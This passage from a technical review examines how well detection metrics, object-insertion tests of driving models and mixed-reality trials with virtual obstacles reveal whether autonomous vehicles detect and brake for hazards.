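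In recent comparisons of complete driving models, some offline scores correlated with simulated driving performance much more strongly than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for models that plan a path from sensor data. The distance between the planned path and a recorded reference path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the simulated driving score, across seven models. A score combining collisions, near-collisions, road departures, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.90, across eight models. Both samples are small, and the results do not show how well AP predicts driving, because none of the offline scores measures object detection.

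Schreier and colleagues trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each detector on 36 simulated drives of about 1.5 km in Carla, always with the same tracker and planner. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between each offline measure and the results of the drives.

| Offline measure | Driving score | Number of collisions |
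|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

AP therefore predicted well which of these detectors led to better driving, and the two measures based on the planned path predicted it less well. Weighting AP by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, which also rewards progress along the route.

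Schreier and colleagues' design probably favoured high correlations. They included half-trained detectors, which widened the range of quality, and differences between good detectors may be harder to predict. They also calculated the offline scores from the sensor data of the same drives, so their results show how detection relates to driving in familiar conditions, but not whether a score from one dataset predicts driving with other cameras or in another city.

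Zhu and colleagues compared three camera detectors in a more recent simulation based on recorded city streets. They tested each detector before and after correction for the new cameras, with two planners that drove for 16 seconds at a time. A drive succeeded if the vehicle caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and did not stop without reason.

| Objects given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
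|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| StreamPETR | 2.9% | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, corrected | 45.0% | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D | 34.6% | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D, corrected | 44.6% | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector | 20.4% | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Autoware's detector, corrected | 40.5% | 82.4% | 58.9% |

With PDM-Closed, correcting a detector always raised the success rate, but the corrected version of Autoware's detector had the highest success rate despite a lower mAP than the other two corrected detectors. With Diffusion Planner, doubling the mAP of Autoware's detector slightly lowered the success rate, and the planner succeeded more often with four of the six detectors than when it was given the true objects. The planner's own errors evidently limited its success.

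The rank correlation between mAP and success, calculated from the table, is 0.70 for PDM-Closed and 0.60 for Diffusion Planner. With only six results, these correlations could be due to chance. The other road users followed their recorded paths, whatever the vehicle did.

Scores for single-frame decisions did not clearly predict safety either. Cong and Luong started simulated drives with different detector outputs and compared the safety results after eight seconds. In the 70 cases where the results differed, the better single-frame decision led to the safer drive 57% of the time, with a 95% interval from 41% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

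A collision count also includes collisions with causes other than detection errors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested braking on 155 simulated routes and found that braking could not have prevented most of the collisions. Some were side or rear impacts, and in others the need to brake arose too late, so detecting more objects would not have let the vehicle avoid them by braking.

### What recalls attribute to detection

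In recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, manufacturers often attribute the fault to a stage after detection. Waymo recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its vehicles hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an unusual angle. Waymo said the software had wrongly predicted the truck's movement. Cruise issued a recall in 2023 after one of its vehicles ran into the rear of an articulated bus, whose movement its software had also wrongly predicted.

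Waymo issued a recall in June 2024 after one of its vehicles hit a utility pole in an alley. The software had given the pole a low damage score, as if hitting it would do little harm, and the map did not include the hard edge of the road. A detector could therefore find the pole in an image test and the vehicle could still hit it.

The cause is less clear in other cases. Waymo's May 2025 recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin objects are hard to detect, but a collision alone does not show whether the detector missed the barrier or the planner responded to it incorrectly. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its vehicles could pass stopped school buses. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the vehicle first stopped and then drove around the bus, so it had probably detected the bus.

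NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it.

Recalls and investigations show that a vehicle can detect an object and still hit it. They do not establish what share of crashes are caused by a failure to detect an object, because they cover selected incidents and a recall filing gives the manufacturer's own account of the cause.

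### The case for recorded data

Recorded data remain the better basis for estimating a detector's ordinary performance. The objects have real shadows, reflections and gaps in their lidar points, and a representative sample contains common and rare conditions in their actual proportions. Suppose a tester samples 400 encounters with obstacles from a vehicle's normal routes, and the detector misses eight. The estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%. If the same detector misses 30% of inserted cars, that may be mainly because the tester chose unusual placements.

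The sample has to represent the vehicle's actual routes, cameras and weather, which public datasets usually do not. It also needs enough separate encounters, because repeated frames of the same parked car are not independent tests. Cong and Luong's nuScenes result came from more than 34,000 frames but only 850 scenes, and a few night scenes determined whether the higher resolution seemed to help or harm braking overall.

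Rare conditions remain a problem even in a well-chosen sample, because it contains few examples of them. If the sample has five cars standing crosswise in the road and the detector finds all five, the true miss rate for such cars could still be as high as 45%.

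## When an inserted object is recognised, does the driving model react?

Many recent driving models take in camera images and the vehicle's recent speed and output a planned path (a list of positions for the next few seconds) rather than bounding boxes. A paired test compares the paths such a model plans for the original and edited scenes. If the edit puts a pedestrian in the way and the planned path still runs through that spot, the model has failed, even if it recognised the pedestrian.

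Some of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to plan paths. Some VLAs also write a short explanation before they plan, for example that the vehicle should slow down for a pedestrian. World-action models (WAMs) start instead from a network trained to generate video. Developers hope the earlier training will help both kinds of model in situations that are rare in driving data.

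### Scoring a reaction

*ReactBench-AD* tests whether driving models react to inserted objects, using 3,228 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI dataset. It inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each scene. The object is placed where the recorded vehicle's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later, so a vehicle that drove on as recorded would hit it.

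A vehicle that would reach the object in τ seconds at a constant speed v must decelerate at v/(2τ) to stop in time. At 36 km/h (10 m/s), this is a moderate 2.5 m/s² if the object is two seconds away, but 10 m/s² if it is half a second away, which is more than the 8 m/s² that the team takes as the limit for a car on a dry road. At half a second, braking could not prevent the collision in 22% of the NAVSIM cases and 28% of the PhysicalAI cases, but it could in all cases at the longer times.

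The team calculates the effect of each edit as

ΔM = M(y_E; S_E) − M(y_O; S_E)

Here S_E is the edited scene, y_E is the path planned for it, y_O is the path planned for the original scene, and M is a measure such as the share of safe paths. The formula scores both paths against the inserted object, so M(y_O; S_E) is the result the model would get by ignoring the object. A path is safe if it causes no at-fault collision in its first four seconds. On NAVSIM, which has the necessary maps, it must also stay on the drivable surface.

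The subtraction matters because a plan can miss an object by luck. One of the six models in the study, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2, ran on NAVSIM with fewer cameras and a different frame rate than it was designed for. When a standing pedestrian was inserted two seconds ahead, 43% of the paths the model had planned for the original scenes missed the pedestrian. Only 11% were safe, because the other paths that missed the pedestrian left the drivable surface or hit something else.

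### How six models reacted

The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when the model could see an object two seconds ahead. The first four models are VLAs and the last two are WAMs.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
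| Alpamayo 2 | PhysicalAI | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The best case was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian on PhysicalAI, where the share of safe plans rose from 2% to 38%. With half a second's warning, no model's share rose by even one percentage point.

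A reaction that comes too late to prevent a collision can still make it less severe. Where both paths ended in a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 reduced its average speed at contact by up to 10 km/h, but the four models tested only on NAVSIM never reduced theirs by as much as 2 km/h. AutoVLA often did not react at all. In 35% of its scenes with a crossing pedestrian, the two paths differed by less than 5 cm on average.

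This is an open-loop test, which scores each plan on its own. A vehicle on the road replans continually, so a model that brakes too gently in one plan might brake harder in the next.

### Recognising the object and acting on it

A driving model might drive through an inserted pedestrian because the figure doesn't look real enough. To check for this, *ReactBench-AD* ran an ordinary object detector, D-FINE-X, on the edited images. The detector found 99.3% of the visible objects.

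The team also tested the models on real obstacles, using 308 NAVSIM scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead. They left the images unaltered and changed only the speed and past positions reported to the model, so that the test vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM use a single image, so the new speed did not contradict their visual input. With 1.5 seconds' warning, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. With two seconds, 23% to 29% were safe. Flaws in the insertion therefore can't be the main reason for these three models' failures.

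The Alpamayo models output their reasoning as text, which gives some idea of what they recognised. On PhysicalAI, inserting a pedestrian usually changed the text to an instruction to slow down or stop for one, but the planned path usually didn't slow enough. Alpamayo 1.5 described the standing pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%, yet Alpamayo 1.5 gained more than twice as many safe plans because it braked harder once it had recognised the pedestrian. By the end of the four-second plan, it was 13.0 km/h slower than in its original plan, compared with 7.7 km/h for Alpamayo 2.

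The results differed for inserted stationary cars, which Alpamayo 1.5 described as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance from the car, which would be reasonable if the car were moving. The team suspects that the models learned to expect cars ahead to be moving because they usually are in the training data. In these cases the models recognised the car but not that it was stationary, so the error occurred before the decision to brake.

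The team also gave the models the image from one version of a scene and the text from the other. An image containing the object improved safety more than a text calling for the vehicle to yield. When the object was visible, the text written for the edited scene also led to safer paths than the text written for the original. But even with a fixed instruction to stop immediately, both models planned paths that collided in most scenes. The instruction raised the share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 and changed it by less than 3 for Alpamayo 2.

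A tester can also remove an object instead of inserting one. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object named in the model's own text and runs the model again to see whether the text, the path or both change.

### Does the information influence the path?

A model's written explanation is only indirect evidence of what it has recognised. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the internal data of Alpamayo 1.5 to find out whether it hits obstacles because it has no information about them, because it can't plan a suitable stop, or because the information has too little influence on its path.

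The researchers built pairs of scenes in Carla that differed only in a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the driving model's planned paths ran into it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier scored the one with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. The representation therefore contained information about the obstacle, but this doesn't prove that the model used it.

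The model could also plan a stop when guided towards one. It builds each path from random noise in several steps, and at each step the team's program, which was given the obstacle's exact position, pushed the path towards stopping short of it. This reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5% without retraining the model. All the remaining collisions involved obstacles 8 m away, where there was sometimes too little room to stop.

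The obstacle had only a weak effect on the model's planned path. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane 8 m ahead, the share of texts with an instruction to stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. In recorded drives, hiding the vehicle's past motion from the model changed the forward part of the path about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

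In 273 recorded scenes, the team also found that the planned distance was related to the vehicle's speed but not to its distance from an obstacle. This is weaker evidence because most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, which the vehicle didn't need to brake for.

Replanning did not solve the problem. In a closed-loop simulation based on recorded drives, the team made a car already in the scene stop ahead of the vehicle. In the 24 scenes where the vehicle had to brake to avoid it, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. The model had no such collisions when the car kept moving. It also avoided the stopped car in all 24 scenes when the program pushed the path towards a stop.

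That last result depended on giving the program the car's exact position and keeping the program on throughout. In a separate Carla test, the program estimated the position from the model's internal data and reduced the share of colliding paths at unfamiliar sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. Estimating the position this way did not work in the simulation of recorded drives. After retraining on those images, the estimator could detect vehicles but still had trouble distinguishing stopped cars from moving ones.

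### Removing pedestrians and painting hazards

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed a real pedestrian instead of inserting an object, and filled the gap with an inpainting network. A detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. The pedestrian in the version that should cause a reaction is real, so an unconvincing figure can't explain why a model ignores it. Any editing artefacts are in the version without the pedestrian. As a control, the team inpainted patches of empty road, which changed the planned path 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

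Six driving models were tested on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. Because the recorded vehicle was often standing still, each scene was also run with reported speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 combinations of scene, speed and model, the path planned without the inserted pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian later went. A model counted as avoiding the pedestrian if the insertion moved its planned path by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the path's average distance from the pedestrian by at least 0.5 m. This happened in only 15 of the 787 combinations, or 1.9%.

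The threshold is fairly strict for a 2.5-second path. Braking at 2 m/s² after one second would shift the planned path by only 0.45 m on average, which falls below the threshold. But a lower threshold would probably not change the conclusion, since the median change in distance from the pedestrian was at most 0.03 m for every model.

Yang and colleagues also darkened images from nuScenes to look like night. This moved the planned paths two to four times as far as removing a pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster, although a driver might reasonably slow down in the dark. Measuring only how much a path changes would therefore give a model credit for reacting to the wrong thing.

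A model can also appear cautious without reacting to anyone. DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver, so its paths seldom reached the pedestrian. Ordinary scores did not distinguish this apparent caution from a reaction to the pedestrian. AutoVLA had the highest NAVSIM score of the six models across all 783 Singapore scenes but came fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near its path.

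Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in this study than in *ReactBench-AD*, where seeing an object often made its plans safer. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera's images and scored a shorter part of the path. They also used no PhysicalAI scenes, on which Alpamayo 1.5 had its best results with pedestrians.

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add hazards to nuScenes scenes from written instructions. Their 3,181 image pairs cover a much wider range of hazards, including collapsed road surfaces and conflicts at junctions. Another model reviewed the edits, and people accepted 163 of the 168 approved edits they checked. Seven driving models planned paths that entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes.

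These unsafe rates are high, but they measure the reaction less directly than the *ReactBench-AD* formula does. The main results score only the path planned for the edited scene, so they don't show how often the original path would have entered the same area. The models' paths shifted by 1.25 to 2.20 m on average after the edit, but changes elsewhere in the image may have caused some of this shift. In *SparseWAM* (2026), which uses similar image pairs, two people checked every edited image for such changes.

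### Teaching a model to brake

Optimising a model for ordinary driving can weaken its reactions. *ReactBench-AD* compared three versions of ReCogDrive from successive stages of training, with objects two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h. The model's score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8, while its gain in safe plans for stationary cars fell from 10.4 to 4.9 and then to 3.3 points. The component that plans the path also changed between the first two versions, which may explain part of the first drop.

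The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several paths and training strengthens the ones with the best scores. Adding dangerous scenes to this stage would probably not help much, because training cannot strengthen a path that the model never tries. The team had the model from the middle stage generate 32 paths for each of 300 dangerous scenes. Training would have strengthened a safe path in only 1.3% of the scenes.

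The team therefore gave this version examples of correct braking. Each example keeps the route the driver took but changes the speed so that the vehicle stops 1 m before the object:

a = min(v² / (2s), 8 m/s²)

Here v is the starting speed and s is the distance to the stopping point. For example, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with an object 12 m ahead has 11 m to stop. The deceleration is 64/22, or 2.9 m/s², and the vehicle stops after 2.75 seconds.

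If every inserted object in the training data required braking, the model could learn to brake whenever it detected signs of editing. The team therefore also made harmless scenes, in which the same object stood or moved about 4 m to the side. In these scenes, the correct path was the one the driver had taken. The training set contained 11,742 dangerous scenes and 11,742 harmless ones, and each pass through it added as many unaltered scenes.

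A standing pedestrian looks much the same in dangerous and harmless scenes, so the model has to use the pedestrian's position to tell them apart. But the harmless cars face the opposite way from the dangerous ones, so the model could partly rely on whether it sees the front or the rear of the car. The study doesn't report results for a model trained without the harmless scenes, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

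The training lasted only three passes and changed only the part of ReCogDrive that plans the path, not the part that interprets the image. The table gives averages over all four warning times.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans, inserted pedestrians and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Gain in safe plans, inserted animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
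| NAVSIM score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The added training scenes contained no animals, so the improvement extended beyond the inserted objects the model had seen. The result for real vehicles is the strongest evidence that the model had not simply learned to brake for editing artefacts, because the images in that test were unaltered. The figure of 46% for plans that were still unsafe overstates how often the model failed to brake when braking could have helped. Speeds in this test were at least 36 km/h, so stopping in time with half a second's warning would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s². Braking alone could therefore have prevented at most about three quarters of the collisions.

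Retraining did not make the model much more hesitant in ordinary driving. On the original NAVSIM scenes, its planned travel distance fell by at least 20% in only 0.9% of cases. But the insertion tests cover only a few types of object, placed close to the vehicle and directly in its path, and starting speeds of 5 to 40 km/h. The tests also score single plans, so they don't show whether the retrained model would stop smoothly and at the right moment in a continuous drive.

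## Can virtual objects be shown to a moving vehicle?

Engineers can use a mixed-reality test to see how a vehicle reacts over a continuous drive. A physical vehicle drives on an empty road or test track while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data. As the vehicle brakes for a virtual pedestrian, the computer updates the view of the pedestrian to match the vehicle's changing position. Nobody gets hurt if the vehicle fails to brake.

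### Adding an object before or after the detector

The simplest mixed-reality tests add the virtual object after the detection step. The planner works from a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, so the computer only has to add an entry to that list or send the planner equivalent information another way.

The University of Michigan has used such a method at its test track, Mcity, since June 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*. The test car, a Lincoln MKZ, broadcasts its position, speed and heading ten times a second. A traffic simulation puts a copy of the car among virtual vehicles and sends back a radio message for each of them at the same rate. In one test a virtual car runs a red light, and in another a virtual train approaches a level crossing. The control software treats the virtual vehicles as real,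 but the car's cameras and lidar still record an empty road.

Other tests add the object before the detector runs, by drawing it into the live camera images and adding its points to the live lidar scans. Only these tests can reveal a blind spot in the detector. Suppose a detector never finds dark cars at the far left of the road, and the tester has a virtual dark car pull out from there. If the computer adds the car to the object list, the planner receives "car, 20 m ahead, 4 m to the left" and the vehicle brakes, passing the test because the detector was bypassed. If the computer instead adds the car to the sensor data, the detector misses it and the vehicle drives on.

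Object-list tests can still help locate a fault. If a vehicle stops for a car added to its object list but not for the same car inserted into its sensor data, the cause is either the detector or the insertion.

### Inserting an object into live data

The methods for inserting objects into recordings, described earlier, also work on a moving vehicle, but the computer has to finish each frame before the vehicle needs it. The steps are:

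1. Locate the vehicle and measure the direction it is facing.
2. Render the virtual object from the current position of each sensor.
3. Compare the object's distance with the measured distance of the scene, so that nearer things hide farther ones.
4. Merge the visible part of the object with the live data.
5. Pass the result to the driving software in the sensor's usual format and at its usual rate.

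*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) applies this procedure to a camera that also measures depth. The tester first defines the path of each virtual road user and the event that sets it moving. The 3D models come from scans of real objects made with a lidar-equipped phone.

Delay is the main difficulty. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.75 m in 50 ms, so if a stationary object straight ahead is rendered from a vehicle position that is 50 ms old, it will appear 0.75 m too far away. With the camera from the earlier examples, a car 20 m away would be 2 pixels too short in the image, but one 5 m away would be 28 pixels too short. Turning also causes sideways errors. If the vehicle turns at 20 degrees a second, its heading changes by one degree in 50 ms, which moves the object about 13 pixels sideways, or 0.35 m at a distance of 20 m.

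The computer could instead hold back each frame until it has rendered the object from the right position. The object would then be in the right place, but the driving software would receive everything 50 ms late, so the vehicle would travel another 0.75 m before it started to brake.

A varying delay can be worse than a constant one. If the delay varies between 30 and 70 ms, the position error at 15 m/s varies between 0.45 and 1.05 m. A parked virtual car could then jump by 0.6 m between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, and a tracker might estimate its speed as 6 m/s.

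### A model car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a vehicle's behaviour around virtual and real obstacles. They used a Donkey Car, a small research vehicle, with a camera and a depth sensor that took the place of a lidar and had a range of 5 m. They tested it in four ways:

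| Test | Vehicle | Sensor data | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual | Simulated | Virtual |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Virtual |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added | Virtual |
| Real world | Real | Real | Real |

The team ran two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 samples from real drives, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system grouped nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path around them. Neither included a neural object detector, so the study shows how well mixed reality reproduces driving behaviour but not how well it reproduces a detector's misses.

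The vehicle drove on two indoor tracks, with two obstacles on each course. On the easy course, both obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. The second track was in a room that the end-to-end network had not seen in training. A run failed if the vehicle hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Driving system and course | Real world | Mixed reality | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulation |
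|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real world in every row. Its paths were also closer to the real ones than the simulated paths were. The team measured this with the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when both are followed from start to finish. It was 0.15 to 0.84 m in mixed reality and 0.31 to 3.73 m in simulation. The study doesn't give the distance between repeated real runs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is ordinary variation.

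Part of this agreement comes from the real background, not the virtual obstacles. In the second room, the end-to-end system left the road in all three real runs, probably because the surroundings were unfamiliar. Mixed reality reproduced these failures because its images showed the same room.

The modular system's results on the hard course are better evidence about the obstacles. Two of its four failures in real runs were collisions, and it also collided twice in mixed reality, at the same location. When the team gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions, the real vehicle completed all eight runs. A test that added the obstacles to the object list would therefore have missed these failures.

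The samples are small, however. With four failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the two failures in the vehicle-in-the-loop test are not clearly a worse match. The driving tests also covered only six obstacle positions.

To check the insertion, the team put real and virtual obstacles in the same places and compared their bounding boxes in the camera images. For a single obstacle in the middle of the view, the IoU was between 0.68 and 0.90. For two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 at a distance of 0.4 m to 0.29 at 1.6 m. The team suspects that lens distortion and calibration errors near the edges of the image caused the drop. Virtual objects may therefore be least accurately placed near the edges, which is a problem for a tester looking for a blind spot at the far left of the road.

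Another limitation was that the program compared real and virtual distances only when merging the depth data, where it kept the nearer one at each pixel. In the camera image, it always drew the virtual object over the real scene. If a real object had stood in front of a virtual one, the image would have shown the virtual object in front, contradicting the depth data.

The vehicle-in-the-loop tests also had almost none of the simulation's errors in distance and turning, as expected, because the real vehicle was driving. With the same throttle commands, the simulated vehicle had travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. However, the real vehicle's braking distance in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests was 5 cm longer than its usual 18 cm. A delay in the position signal that triggered the brakes could explain this, since the vehicle covers 5 cm in about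 0.12 seconds at its reported speed of 0.43 m/s.

Placing virtual objects accurately would be harder on a real road. Four cameras around the track located the vehicle 100 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre in a calibration test. In the straight-line tests, the vehicle averaged about 0.6 m/s, so a delay of 50 ms would have misplaced an object by only 3 cm. A full-size vehicle on an ordinary road has no such cameras and travels many times faster.

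### A physical robot with virtual sensors

Some tests described as mixed reality use no real camera or lidar data. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026), small robots drive around a laboratory at Boston University while the simulator Carla moves a virtual copy of each robot through a city. The virtual copies carry simulated cameras and lidars, and the robots drive using data from these simulated sensors, along with their own motion measurements and radio messages. By the definitions in the table above, this is a vehicle-in-the-loop test.

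The set-up lets a few robots share the road with many virtual vehicles, in any weather that Carla can simulate. In one experiment, the team adjusted its controller using data from twelve vehicles, five of them physical robots. In the final tests, all vehicles with this controller reached their destinations without a collision, while the other controllers had success rates between 50% and 77%. This comparison within one set-up does not show that the robots would behave the same way with real sensor data, and it cannot reveal a blind spot that depends on real images.

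### From a patent to trucks on a test track

The patent *Simulating virtual objects* covers a system for testing a whole autonomous vehicle. The system stores at least two paths for a virtual object and picks one at random, so the same test can unfold in different ways. It sends simulated sensor data for the object on that path to the vehicle's computer, which drives using both this data and data about the real surroundings. The main claims don't specify whether "simulated sensor data" means pixels and lidar points or finished detections, so the object may not have to pass through the detector.

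Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims to alter a truck's raw camera and lidar data while it is moving. In *The ultimate driving test for AI*, its founder and chief executive, Urtasun (2025), writes that a version of the company's simulator runs on the truck's own computer and makes the changes within "a few milliseconds". The truck drives on a closed track and can meet virtual traffic jams, jaywalking pedestrians or roadworks. Urtasun says Waabi had used the method for more than two years. *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports that the company was preparing to launch driverless trucks later that year.

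A processing time of 5 ms would cause an error of 12.5 cm at 25 m/s, so the method could be fast enough for motorway speeds. But the total delay also includes the time to locate the truck and read its sensors, and Urtasun gives no figures for these. The post also does not compare the truck's reactions to virtual and physical obstacles.

In March 2025, Waabi claimed a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the company can set up the simulator with the exact route a real truck drove. The score doesn't show that a detector on a moving truck responds to an inserted car as it would to a real one. Its meaning also depends on the drives it covers. On a quiet motorway, a real truck and a simulated one may follow almost the same path because both stay in their lane.

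### How virtual and physical trials should agree

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the differences between simulated and real tests. Twenty-one used mixed reality to reduce these differences. Across all kinds of test, 76 studies used full-size vehicles and nine used small vehicles or robots. Full-size vehicles appeared most often in studies of vehicle motion.

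*Sim-on-Wheels* is one of the studies that used a full-size vehicle, and its measurements included image similarity, braking and running time, according to the survey. The comparison of failures across all four kinds of test used the model car, and Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did not test whether their results also hold for full-size vehicles.

The survey recommends comparing the pass or fail result of each virtual trial with that of a matching physical trial. Suppose a tester tries 100 placements, each with a virtual obstacle and a physical one:

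| | Physical trial passed | Physical trial failed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual trial passed | 80 | 6 |
| Virtual trial failed | 4 | 10 |

The virtual and physical results agree in 90 cases, but a virtual test that always reported a pass would agree in 84. The virtual trials reproduced ten of the 16 physical failures. The six they missed would give engineers false confidence, while the four failures that occurred only in the virtual trials would lead engineers to look for faults that may not exist. The survey recommends reporting these two kinds of disagreement separately, and separating routine cases from those close to the limit between pass and fail.

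Close to that limit, the tester has to compare failure rates over repeated virtual and physical runs. The modular system on the model car failed half of its real runs on the hard course. If a vehicle fails half the time in both kinds of run, a single virtual run and a single physical run will disagree half the time, even if the virtual objects are inserted perfectly. The tester would need about 60 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 25% one.

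To judge whether the test can find blind spots, the tester would also need to compare the detector's output for the physical and virtual obstacles. A vehicle may stop for both even though the detector found the physical one at 60 m and the virtual one only at 30 m. The trials should therefore record how far away each obstacle is when the detector first finds it and how often the detector then loses it, with the obstacles at several positions across the road and in different light.

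The physical obstacle can also be unrealistic. Testers can't send people or occupied cars into the path of a vehicle that may not stop, so they use dummies and other props, which Urtasun calls "fundamentally unrealistic". If a detector finds a virtual pedestrian but misses a dummy, the dummy's lack of realism may be the reason. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing detections before the braking trials, while the vehicle is slow or parked and they can use real cars and people at a safe distance.

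### What standards accept

Official guidelines allow virtual tests as evidence under certain conditions. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations, recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify applying the results to conditions outside that comparison. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken, gives a wider framework for judging such evidence.

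Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that requires checks of the simulation model and physical trials to verify the results. The protocol allows idealised perception, in which the driving system receives correct information about its surroundings. A car can therefore do well in such a test even if its detector would have missed the obstacles.

The survey calls for measurable criteria to determine how much disagreement is acceptable for a given safety claim. ASAM, an industry standards body, is working on a way for companies to exchange information about simulation quality, but has not yet released a standard for this.
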